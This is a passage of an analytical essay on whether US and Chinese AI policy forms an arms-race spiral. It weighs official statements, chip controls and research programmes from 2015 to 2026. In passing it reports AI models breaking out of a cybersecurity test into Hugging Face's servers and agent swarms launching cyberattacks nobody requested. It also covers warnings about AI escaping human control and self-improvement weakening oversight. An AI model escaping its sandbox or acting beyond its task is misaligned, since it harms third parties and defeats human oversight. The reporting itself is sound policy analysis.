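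Statements by company leaders count against this side. Brookings treats Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions who talk about AGI, but the ChinaTalk Believer cites others. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and the head of MiniMax compared the pursuit of it to the Long March. The Skeptic can cite Robin Li of Baidu, who thinks today's AI is far from AGI.

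Johnson takes Wu's statement that AGI is a certainty as evidence of what "the Party-state" believes, but Wu runs a company, and his reason for wanting AGI is commercial. The ChinaTalk Believer quotes him as saying that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. Someone can believe that without believing that the first country to get AGI will dominate the rest.

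The two sides also argue about spending. In early 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure. The ChinaTalk Skeptic calculates that this is about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but that money is for fields ranging from chips to biomanufacturing. Four American companies have announced a combined $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings.

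The Believer answers that American export controls stop China from buying the chips it would need to spend more. The Skeptic says that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small clusters, many of which were underused. China's low spending could therefore be due to a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in AGI.

Brookings reports that after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing limited imports of them to help its own chip industry. This decision is more revealing because Beijing made it freely. A government that thought AGI was close and decisive would have bought every chip it could get. A deterrence theorist could say that a patient rival prepares for a long race by making sure nobody can cut off its supplies, but that strategy makes sense only for leaders who think they have years to spare.

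### Growth, order and the fear of falling behind

Most of what the Chinese government publishes about AI is about the economy. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), published in the Party theory journal Hongqi Wengao, the invited expert Yang Jianlei calls AI a "production tool" and denies that it is a form of digital life. He thinks China's advantages are its electricity, its data and a manufacturing base that covers every category of industry. He wants the country to give up the Western habit of piling up computing power, which he calls an aesthetics of violence. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026), from late November, presents AI as a new engine of growth and cites robotic arms and driverless mining trucks as examples.

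China's leaders want order too. In September 2026, after a week in which American AI companies talked about the end of humanity, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) described Beijing as more worried about people using AI to tear society apart. The ChinaTalk Skeptic recalls that in 2023 Baidu had to wait months for regulators before releasing its chatbot to the public. Xi has also complained of too much enthusiasm. He asked officials in July 2025 whether every province should be going into AI, computing power and electric cars, according to a Jamestown article that the user JumpCrisscross posted to a discussion forum.

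These domestic aims could explain "AI+", the licensing rules, the limits on chip imports and most of the spending. They are a weaker explanation for the language of rivalry in the same newspapers and journals. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily that AI was the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". In spring 2026 the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a survey by Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*. It also published *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the frontier and competitive landscape of AI") (Yu, 2026), in which the head of a state think tank repeated Xi's view that AI is a strategic question for the country.

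Some Chinese writers want dominance but have little interest in AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng compares the country's open-source models with Mao's tactic of encircling the cities from the countryside, because they draw in foreign developers and poorer countries first. He contrasts this with speculative American attempts at AGI. *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* ("Let the thoroughbred of AI run fast and steadily") (Chen and Li, 2026), a commentary in the People's Daily, uses the phrase "winner takes all". Chen and Li's reason is that users get locked into whichever group of products becomes established first. This claim about markets is much closer to David Sacks's idea of winning than to Bostrom's.

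The Chinese military press comes nearer to a decisive-advantage claim. *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the track of intelligentization"), published by China Military Online on 25 November 2026, compares preparing for AI-driven war to a quiz in which the fastest contestant gets to answer. The writer, Zhang Xicheng, wants China to seize time, opportunities and priority before its rivals do, and warns that anyone even slightly late will find it very hard to catch up. But his subject is drones, sensors and quantum technology, and he spends much of the article criticizing units that use new equipment in the old way. He also calls failure to respond the greatest risk, so fear may motivate him as much as ambition.

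Fear of falling behind has a long history in China. CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) reports that analysts trace a warning Xi gave in July 2026 to an old national story about how China suffered for missing earlier technological revolutions. Leaders who grew up with that story might put a very low value on coming second (s in the small game), even if they had never thought about AGI.

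In the same month, Xi also told an international conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "placing one country's security over that of others", according to CNA's *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026). He opposed dominance when speaking to foreigners but asked the Politburo for superiority. An American who distrusts China will think the Politburo speech is the honest one. Someone more sympathetic will say that a country short of advanced chips may want to get ahead so that nobody can dominate it. Xi's words fit a security seeker and an expansionist about equally well. The Chinese texts are better evidence of what the leaders believe about AGI than of what they would do with a lead.

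### An "intelligence explosion" in *Qiushi*

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published an article signed Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance") (Qing, 2026). Qing warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

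jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It is less clear how much it tells us about policy. Some people take the article as the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers think 智能爆发 means something looser, a burst of intelligence. The passage is also very short. Qing spends far more of the article on deepfakes, hackers who attack water and power systems, American export controls, and the few rich countries that own 87% of the world's large models.

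Eleven days later, Qiushi's website published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance"). It repeated the earlier article's proposals for red lines, human control and cooperation that starts with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief. It did not mention an intelligence explosion and, like the earlier article, did not call for slowing AI development.

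Similar worries had appeared in the official press earlier in the year. In February China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) included an interview with Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the heading "Better slow than sorry". In July two OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's servers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026), a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, retold Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. Zhong said that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk, and blamed the incident on America's lack of attention to safety. But he said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer.

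Qing describes an intelligence explosion as a danger to everyone and mentions no advantage for the country that gets there first. In the model by Abraham and her colleagues, a government that thinks this way is a good candidate for restraint, because it sees a large shared harm and no extra benefit from winning. Its view may change, because an official who accepts that AI could escape everyone's control may soon ask what would happen if the Americans kept control of it.

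### Huang Ping, Victor Gao and the laboratories

*Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reports on a July 2026 article by Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's campus in Shenzhen. Huang warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security in an AI "knockout game" with the United States, and that its decline could even affect the balance of power over Taiwan. He wants strong state support for open-source AI. He also wants basic research to move from state universities to technology companies, because he thinks bureaucratic targets at the universities stifle creativity.

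Huang's article appeared on a social media account run by an institute where he is deputy director. It shows that at least one Chinese scholar holds something close to the American view that nobody can safely come second. It is also a complaint, since Huang urges Beijing to overhaul its research system, which suggests he thinks Beijing could be racing harder.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a think tank, was blunter. He told a conference in Malaysia that "China will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and suggested that Chinese control of rare earths could stop Washington from turning its AI into military power. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reported this as a warning from China, but Gao does not speak for the government. His position is much like the one Hendrycks and colleagues predicted superpowers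 would take, though they expected sabotage rather than the use of mineral supplies. An expansionist could make the same promise while seeking AI dominance for his own country.

The biggest change in 2026 was that people in Chinese laboratories began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. By June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this field. In September, researchers from leading universities and technology companies published a report called "The Last AI Built by Humans". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes the report as a plan for AI that improves without human intervention.

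Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), gave a working example the same month. AI agents had done most of the tuning of the system that runs one of the company's models, making it about three times as productive within two weeks, according to *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (Lü, 2026). Tang said the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. People still set the goals and review every risky change. ifeng's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) adds that Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it for self-improving AI. By November, Tang was calling self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warning that it could weaken human oversight (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*).

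Some of the ChinaTalk Skeptic's facts are now out of date. In early 2025 the Skeptic said that no one in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, and that no major start-up, except possibly DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. Zhipu now runs its system on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, though it uses them to serve customers, and its latest funding round alone raised more than $4 billion.

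jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, even the people building the technology may not accept the decisive-advantage claim, which rests mostly on what happens after AGI. The government is further away still. ChinaTalk said in 2025 that it might change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public. The tone has begun to change, and investors have backed one company's plan for self-improving AI, but there is no public evidence that Beijing has gathered the country's chips and researchers into a single project to build AGI.

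## Whether each side's policy changed after the other's claims and moves

If American claims and controls were frightening China into a race, Chinese policy should have changed soon after them, in ways Beijing had not already planned. An ambitious China, or one with its own domestic timetable, would mostly have kept to its existing plans. Washington says it is responding too, so the same test applies to American policy.

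### Go, the White House reports and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the Chinese board game Go. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) reports that two professors who advised on China's 2017 AI plan called the match a "Sputnik moment". Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* also reported that two advisers thought the Go defeats had contributed to the plan's ambitions. Both accounts come from the New York Times, so they count as one piece of evidence, and the newspaper didn't name the professors.

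The Chinese army's interest is better documented. In April 2016 military thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for command decisions. A few months later a publication from the Central Military Commission's operations centre argued that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command, as CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) recounts. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank.)

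In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI. China's State Council issued a plan in July 2017 that clearly resembled them. Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania, in *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), listed the shared items, including long-term research funding, cooperation between government and technology companies, and training for AI specialists. They said a reader could understandably think that the Chinese drafters had consulted the White House reports.

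Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* quotes Kania's later explanation for the borrowing, which was that Beijing had taken the reports as a sign that the United States was about to launch a major national AI strategy. That strategy largely failed to appear, so China may have been responding to an American programme that didn't exist.

This looks like the start of a spiral, though a Chinese official could also have copied the White House reports because they were good. The reports described what machine learning could do for the economy and national security, and they made no threats. Ding considers both possibilities, that Beijing saw itself in a contest with Washington and that it used American policy as a template. He also warns that Americans may assume too readily that China reacts to events as they would.

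China was also planning for AI before any of this. In 2015 the government listed it as the eleventh item in its "Internet Plus" policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. Zeng (2020), in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, cites a count of 20 AI plans that 14 provinces had announced by the end of 2016. Eleven of those plans date from 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee. The count seems generous, since one of Zeng's examples of early AI planning is a Guangdong smart manufacturing scheme, but some provinces clearly wanted AI industries before the central government had a national strategy.

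In February 2017 Beijing added AI to its list of scientific megaprojects, which brings substantial funding. In March the science minister promised that a national AI plan would come soon (Wilson Center, 2017). AlphaGo didn't beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie, until May, so his defeat can't have prompted the plan, though it may have influenced the final wording.

Zeng thinks the national plan was mostly an upgrade of local schemes. Provinces competing for money relabelled what they were already doing and presented it as a response to Beijing's call. He thinks most provincial officials were focused on growth and gave little thought to geopolitics. This explains the number of plans well, but not why the State Council made AI a national priority in 2017 rather than, say, 2020. The Go match and the American reports probably account for some of the timing and much of the plan's format.

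The Chinese army is a better case for the spiral model. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a "Third Offset", a strategy for keeping its military advantage through new technology. Ding reports that Chinese defence analysts followed it closely and that the army revised its modernisation plans to put more money into AI. But the army was already modernising fast, and CNAS notes that China's military spending tripled between 2007 and 2017. The Pentagon's announcement may therefore have changed what the army bought more than how much it spent.

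### How Washington read the 2017 plan

The headline of Axios' *China declares AI war with US* (2017) shows how some Americans took the Chinese plan, although the article mentioned that the Obama administration had published its own paper nine months earlier. A New York Times article, *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, reported that American technologists saw the plan as a direct challenge to their country's lead. It also noted that the plan closely resembled the American reports.

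The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* went further, calling Chinese dominance of AI and its military uses likely unless Washington changed course, and asking for a surge of funding like the one that followed Sputnik. DigiChina's *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, written by specialists who had read the plan closely, warned against treating it as a ploy for world domination, because the plan's drafters were mainly concerned with problems such as the cost of health care for an ageing population.

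Zeng complains that the alarm rested on a belief that China had a unified masterplan, and that Americans who believed this then urged Washington to adopt something similar. Other Americans thought China had copied its plan from the United States.

American policy changed slowly after the alarm. Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, nineteen months after the Chinese plan. It directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets but provided no new money. Any Chinese officials watching for an American response in those years would have seen many articles but little spending.

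### The chip controls of October 2022

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would try to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips. It had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) named AI as one of several important computing technologies but didn't mention AGI.

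He also praised the export controls on Russia, which he said had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers. He said such controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Three weeks later, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese officials therefore had to interpret a statement of intent and a costly act at almost the same time.

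Some of the thinking behind the controls was also about AGI. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling the hardware it runs on. People in AI safety circles had developed it to prevent misuse by anyone. In 2021 and 2022, he argues, its supporters came to focus on China, fearing it might reach AGI first and use it to gain an advantage. Triolo is a critic of the controls, and Sullivan's public case for them was broader. But if Triolo's history is right, the controls and the claim that AGI is decisive developed together.

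China's policy changed in the following months. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a "Catch-Up Era" that began in late 2022. In April 2023 regulators drafted rules that would have required companies to guarantee that everything their models learned from or produced was true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and in July the government issued a much softer version.

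The controls were one reason for the change. Singer and Sheehan say that in late 2022 the controls seemed to pose a major, "even existential", risk to Chinese AI. But OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the controls, and it showed how far Chinese developers had fallen behind. China's economy grew only 3.1% that year, and people protested against the Covid lockdowns. Any government in this position might have gone easier on its technology companies. Singer and Sheehan find the same pattern since 2017, with Beijing encouraging growth when it thinks it is behind and tightening control when it feels strong.

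Spending on chips is harder to interpret than it looks:

- In 2014 China set up a national chip fund, which had raised more than $20 billion by early 2018. According to Ding, the goal was to raise $138 billion in all for chip investment around the country.
- In 2015 the Made in China 2025 plan set a target for Chinese companies to supply 40% of the country's mobile phone chips.
- In August 2022, two months before the controls, Biden signed a law that put $52 billion into American chipmaking and research.
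- In May 2024 China announced the third round of its fund, the $47.5 billion that Werner counts among its responses to American pressure.

The third round was more than twice what the fund had raised by early 2018. China may have sped up because the United States cut off its supplies, or the programme may have been growing anyway, since the round was only about a third of the target China had in mind in 2014. Beijing could also have been responding to the American subsidies rather than the controls.

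In March 2023 China's State Council said that external "containment" made faster progress towards self-reliance necessary, according to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). A government can cite a foreign threat to justify something it wants for other reasons. But the commission, which is usually critical of Beijing, also says that China's state technology programmes have often grown out of fear of domination by more advanced foreign powers, and gives the atomic bomb of 1964 as an example. If that is right, the age of China's plans is weaker evidence of ambition than American hawks usually assume.

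China's clearest response to the chip controls was a trade measure that had little to do with building AI. Triolo writes that by May 2025 China had retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths. A government interested only in growth would have kept selling them. But the United States was also raising tariffs on Chinese goods that spring, so the bans weren't a response to the chip controls alone.

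### An American call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the USCC asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners approved. They wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the project. This is the Pentagon's highest priority rating, and it would put the project's orders ahead of others.

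The commission presented little evidence that China was in such a race. Its main findings on AI were that the United States led in models and total computing power, and that the United States and like-minded countries led in advanced chips. It also found that China was making rapid progress and pursuing "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models, but the findings identify no Chinese programme to build AGI.

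One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for support for this claim. His article in Obsolete, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, reports that AGI appears only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that America should race to build it. Lovely compares Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four while America had dozens.

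Lovely also found mistakes that suggest the commission didn't know the technology well, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The recommendation's definition of AGI is also confused, because it covers systems that are as good as humans but requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, argued for it without relying on evidence of a Chinese programme. He told Axios in February 2025 that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This is much like Richard Perle's advice on the Soviet Union, to arm when in doubt, and it leaves out the same possibility, that the rival might arm in response. Kuiken allowed for China being secretly ahead, but not for China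 starting to race because Congress had funded an American project.

China's public reaction was mild. The Hong Kong government rejected the report the day after it came out, but RTHK's *HK rejects latest US congressional report* (2024) shows that the government was angry about criticism of the city's national security law. Nine days after the report, the state-run China Daily published *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), which focused mostly on a proposal to end China's normal trade status. That change could have meant tariffs of at least 35%.

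The article quoted only an American professor on AGI, who said that Washington looked defensive and saw a threat in nearly all technology from China. The one Chinese scholar in the article discussed trade. The Politburo held its study session on AI five months later, and the official summary didn't mention AGI.

The commission's call for a crash programme to reach AGI first was a very clear provocation in the spiral model's terms, but Beijing seems to have done little in response. One possible reason is that the commission only gives advice. Chinese officials follow American politics closely enough to know that Congress ignores many of its recommendations, and Congress didn't set up the programme.

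Another reason may be that they weren't worried about coming second. In a comment that Lovely reprinted, the essayist Gwern passes on what the physicist Steve Hsu heard from officials, investors and researchers in China in 2024. Hsu found a "quiet confidence" that China could let the Americans spend the money, catch up a few years later and make the products more cheaply. This account is second-hand and predates much of the recent progress in AI, but it would explain why the commission's proposal drew so little reaction.

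The commission has since shifted its emphasis. USCC's staff paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) focuses on how China uses open models in its factories and collects industrial data there. It warns that even successful controls on computing power for training may not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. Here Americans were responding to China's actual conduct.

### DeepSeek in Washington

Kuiken and his colleagues took DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 as confirmation of their view. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. In May, Kuiken said he assumed that China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should assume so "at all times" (The Washington Times, 2025).

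If a good Chinese model means that China is ahead of expectations, and a mediocre one means that China is hiding its best models, nothing China releases can count against the theory. Jervis wanted people in such debates to say what would change their minds. Kuiken could reply that he has to assume the worst about a government that hides its best work. But American laboratories also withhold stronger models, and a Chinese analyst who followed his rule would have to assume the worst about them.

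R1 seems to have surprised Beijing as well as Washington, which treated it as a move by China. Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese leaders who hadn't expected their own developers to do so well. A private company's success made these leaders more confident about AI at home, and they responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraging local governments to use AI more widely. Some Americans saw the same event as evidence of a state plan to overtake the United States.

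In April 2025, three months after R1, the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The ban was probably in part a response to DeepSeek, but Washington had been tightening the controls since 2022. In January 2025, a few days before R1 came out, the Biden administration had issued its AI Diffusion Framework, a rule to keep Chinese companies from getting restricted chips anywhere in the world. A Chinese analyst would have trouble telling whether the Americans were reacting or following a plan, as American analysts do with China's chip fund.

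Triolo reports that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said people had overhyped DeepSeek and that it wasn't a threat, though it might become a closer competitor with enough computing power. Clark used DeepSeek's weakness to argue for keeping the controls that Amodei had wanted to tighten because of R1.

### The Genesis Mission and China's science network

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which is to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research. The order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to name 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show that the platform worked. It called the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", although the mission is about using AI for science, not building AGI.

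On 23 December, 29 days later, China launched an AI agent that can run research projects on its national supercomputing network. A scientist types a request in ordinary language, and the agent divides the task, finds computing power, runs the simulations and writes a report. The network's operators say that work that used to take a day now takes about an hour. More than a thousand institutions could use it.

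The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*, a report that first appeared in the South China Morning Post, presents the agent as a system to "take on" Genesis. Further down, the same report calls Genesis "Washington's answer" to "AI+", which had also called for using AI to speed up science. So a reader can find China replying to America and America replying to China in one article. The dates explain how this is possible:

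| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | "Internet Plus" lists AI among its fields | |
| September 2022 | | Sullivan mentions a possible national AI research resource |
| 2023 | Supercomputing network begins | |
| April 2024 | Network opens officially in Tianjin | |
| November 2024 | | USCC calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| August 2025 | "AI+" calls for faster science through AI | |
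| 24 November 2025 | | Trump launches the Genesis Mission |
| 23 December 2025 | AI agent starts work on the network | |

Which country appears to be responding to the other depends on when the account starts. If it starts in November 2025, China appears to respond within a month, but if it starts in August, the United States appears to respond within three months. If it starts in 2022, China's network looks like a response to Sullivan's idea of a shared national facility for AI research, though nobody seems to have claimed that.

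China's network of more than 30 supercomputing centres was already more than a year old, so it wasn't built in those 29 days. Engineers might have hurried to finish the agent, or officials might have chosen a launch date that would invite the comparison, but The Star gives no evidence of either. It quotes two Chinese scientists from the launch, and both talk about how AI is changing research without mentioning the United States.

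The case that Genesis was a reply to "AI+" is no stronger. "AI+" wasn't new in August 2025 either. Jamestown Foundation's *AI initiatives multiply after years of experimentation* finds the label in the Chinese press in 2018 and in local policy from about 2019, and Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, traces the formula to "Internet Plus". Faster science was also only one of the aims of the national version.

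Li Yan, who directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, saw Trump's Genesis Mission order as a response to China. In *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), he writes that the order names no country but is clearly aimed at Chinese competition. He thinks Washington had found that keeping chips from China wasn't enough.

Li doesn't take the comparison with the Manhattan Project seriously. He argues that the bomb was a single breakthrough that a government could reach by concentrating its resources, whereas AI advances through constant improvement by many people, and no country can monopolise it. He also doubts that Genesis will work, because Trump has cut research funding and the American power grid is short of electricity. Anyone who shares Li's view of AI has no reason to fear that Genesis will give America a decisive lead.

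Zhang (2025) was more scornful in *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*. He writes that the American government owned the research in the 1940s but is now a mere "tenant" that has to get its technology from private companies. He counted six places where the order makes the work "subject to available appropriations", meaning that Congress hadn't yet provided the money.

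Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai took the opposite view. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe Genesis as a nationwide mobilisation comparable to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project, and as a sign of America's sense of urgency about technological competition.

Zhang saw an American boast without the money to back it, and under the deterrence model an ambitious rival would ignore such a claim. The Fudan scholars saw real effort, which would worry the frightened rival of the spiral model and might make an ambitious one more cautious. Some officials in Beijing would presumably agree with Zhang and others with the Fudan scholars, and the government's public actions over the following month don't show which view it held.

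### What the timing can show

A short interval between an American announcement and a Chinese one is weak evidence that the second was a response to the first, because both countries announce AI programmes so often. If Beijing launched six notable programmes a year at random times, the chance of at least one in the 30 days after a given American announcement would be about 39%. With twelve a year, it would be about 63%, so journalists looking for a Chinese reply would usually find a programme that looked like one, even if nobody in Beijing had read the American announcement.

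Planning that predates the other side's move is better evidence against a spiral, but it doesn't rule one out, because governments and companies respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Singer and Sheehan note that the 2022 controls did modest damage partly because Chinese buyers had already stockpiled chips. Going by dates alone, those purchases would seem unrelated to the controls. In Kania's account of 2017, Beijing similarly prepared for an American strategy that never came. On the American side, Kuiken proposed his Manhattan Project before he could cite DeepSeek as a Chinese surprise.

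A stronger sign of a response is an act that requires the country to give something up and makes little sense without the provocation. China's mineral bans meet this test. The softer AI rules of 2023 partly meet it, since Beijing gave up some political control, but ChatGPT and the economy gave it at least as much reason to soften the rules as the chip controls did. Nothing comparable followed the USCC's call for an AGI project. American technology seems to have influenced Beijing more than American rhetoric did. AlphaGo and ChatGPT each came before a real change in Chinese policy, and neither was a claim about which country would dominate.

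That is some evidence against the version of the spiral argument in which talk alone starts a race. It isn't decisive, because the loudest claims came from people who couldn't act on them, and Chinese officials may have been waiting to see whether the US government would. When the government acted, it usually made a claim around the same time. Sullivan announced the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible three weeks before the controls. A Chinese planner who then put more money into chips could have been reacting to the lost supplies, the stated aim, or what the two together suggested about American intentions.

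The effects of the rhetoric and the controls would be easier to tell apart if Washington kept the rhetoric while easing the controls, or kept the controls while dropping the rhetoric. It has since eased some of the controls by letting Nvidia sell better chips to China, while Trump has continued to talk about winning.

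## How Beijing reads American restraint

The United States can show restraint by letting China buy its chips or by slowing down its own AI. Washington has allowed some chip sales since 2025, and in September 2026 the heads of several American companies called for a slowdown. A security seeker that believes this restraint is real should hold back too, while an expansionist should use the time to catch up. But either kind of state could decide that the restraint isn't real, as Soviet officials seem to have done with American restraint over anthrax.

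### Chips that China did not rush to buy

In July 2025, three months after banning sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Trump administration decided to allow them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that China was getting only America's fourth-best chip, and that the idea was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China.

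Beijing showed little gratitude for the relaxed chip controls. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Brookings reported that Beijing limited imports of that chip too.

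An expansionist state in a hurry would have stocked up on American chips before Washington changed its policy again. Chinese companies might well have done so, but Beijing didn't let them. A state that wanted security and felt reassured might have relaxed its drive to make its own chips, and Beijing didn't do that either.

The deterrence model fits better if the concession Beijing noticed was the trade deal. China restricted rare earth exports in spring 2025, and Washington then reopened chip sales, so a Chinese official could conclude that pressure works. In October 2025 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which look like the further demands that the deterrence model expects after a concession. But they also look like retaliation, because ten days earlier Washington had extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. The two governments suspended both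 measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of the month.

The chip sales were a poor way to reassure Beijing. A government that had cut off the H20 in April could do so again, and Lutnick had said publicly that the purpose was to make China dependent on American technology. A Chinese official who believed him would have seen the sales as another way for America to stay ahead. David Sacks thought of winning in the same terms, and Beijing had good reason to refuse the chips, whatever it thought about AGI.

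### A plan to slow down and stay ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

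Amodei didn't want to stop training new models. Under his plan, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. The democracies would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, if they could find ways to check compliance. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

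In the plan, China is both a future partner and the reason not to slow down too much. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected Chinese projects to take risks with the control of AI that American companies were trying to avoid. If they kept control anyway, he thought, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation and the use of data centres abroad. These measures, he wrote, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", when he thinks AI will matter most to the balance of power.

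*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) identifies the rule that connects the two halves of the plan. American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If they are six months ahead, they have six months to spend on safety. If the controls also cut China's rate of progress by a quarter, China will make only three years' progress in the next four, and the Americans will have eighteen months, twelve of which come from holding China back.

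Amodei also wants the lead to grow, and the companies can't use the same months for both safety and staying ahead. A Chinese official can't know how they would divide those months, and might also ask when the slowdown would start. The Global Times, a state-run Chinese tabloid, cites a 2026 Stanford report that puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If the lead is that small, Amodei's rule leaves American companies little room to slow down until the controls have widened it.

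In the small game of trust, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each side. Amodei's plan offers China a worse outcome, because the Americans move more carefully but China falls further behind and has to rely on their good intentions. If China's leaders think coming second would be a catastrophe, they would value this offer at close to −8. They would object whether they were frightened or ambitious, so their objections are weak evidence of which they are.

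Some Americans and Britons thought that Amodei was offering China far too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had just repeated that whoever wins AI wins. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he worries that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He also accuses Amodei of assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state, which is a little unfair, since the passage he quotes begins with the risk that it wouldn't.

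### What the two ministries were answering

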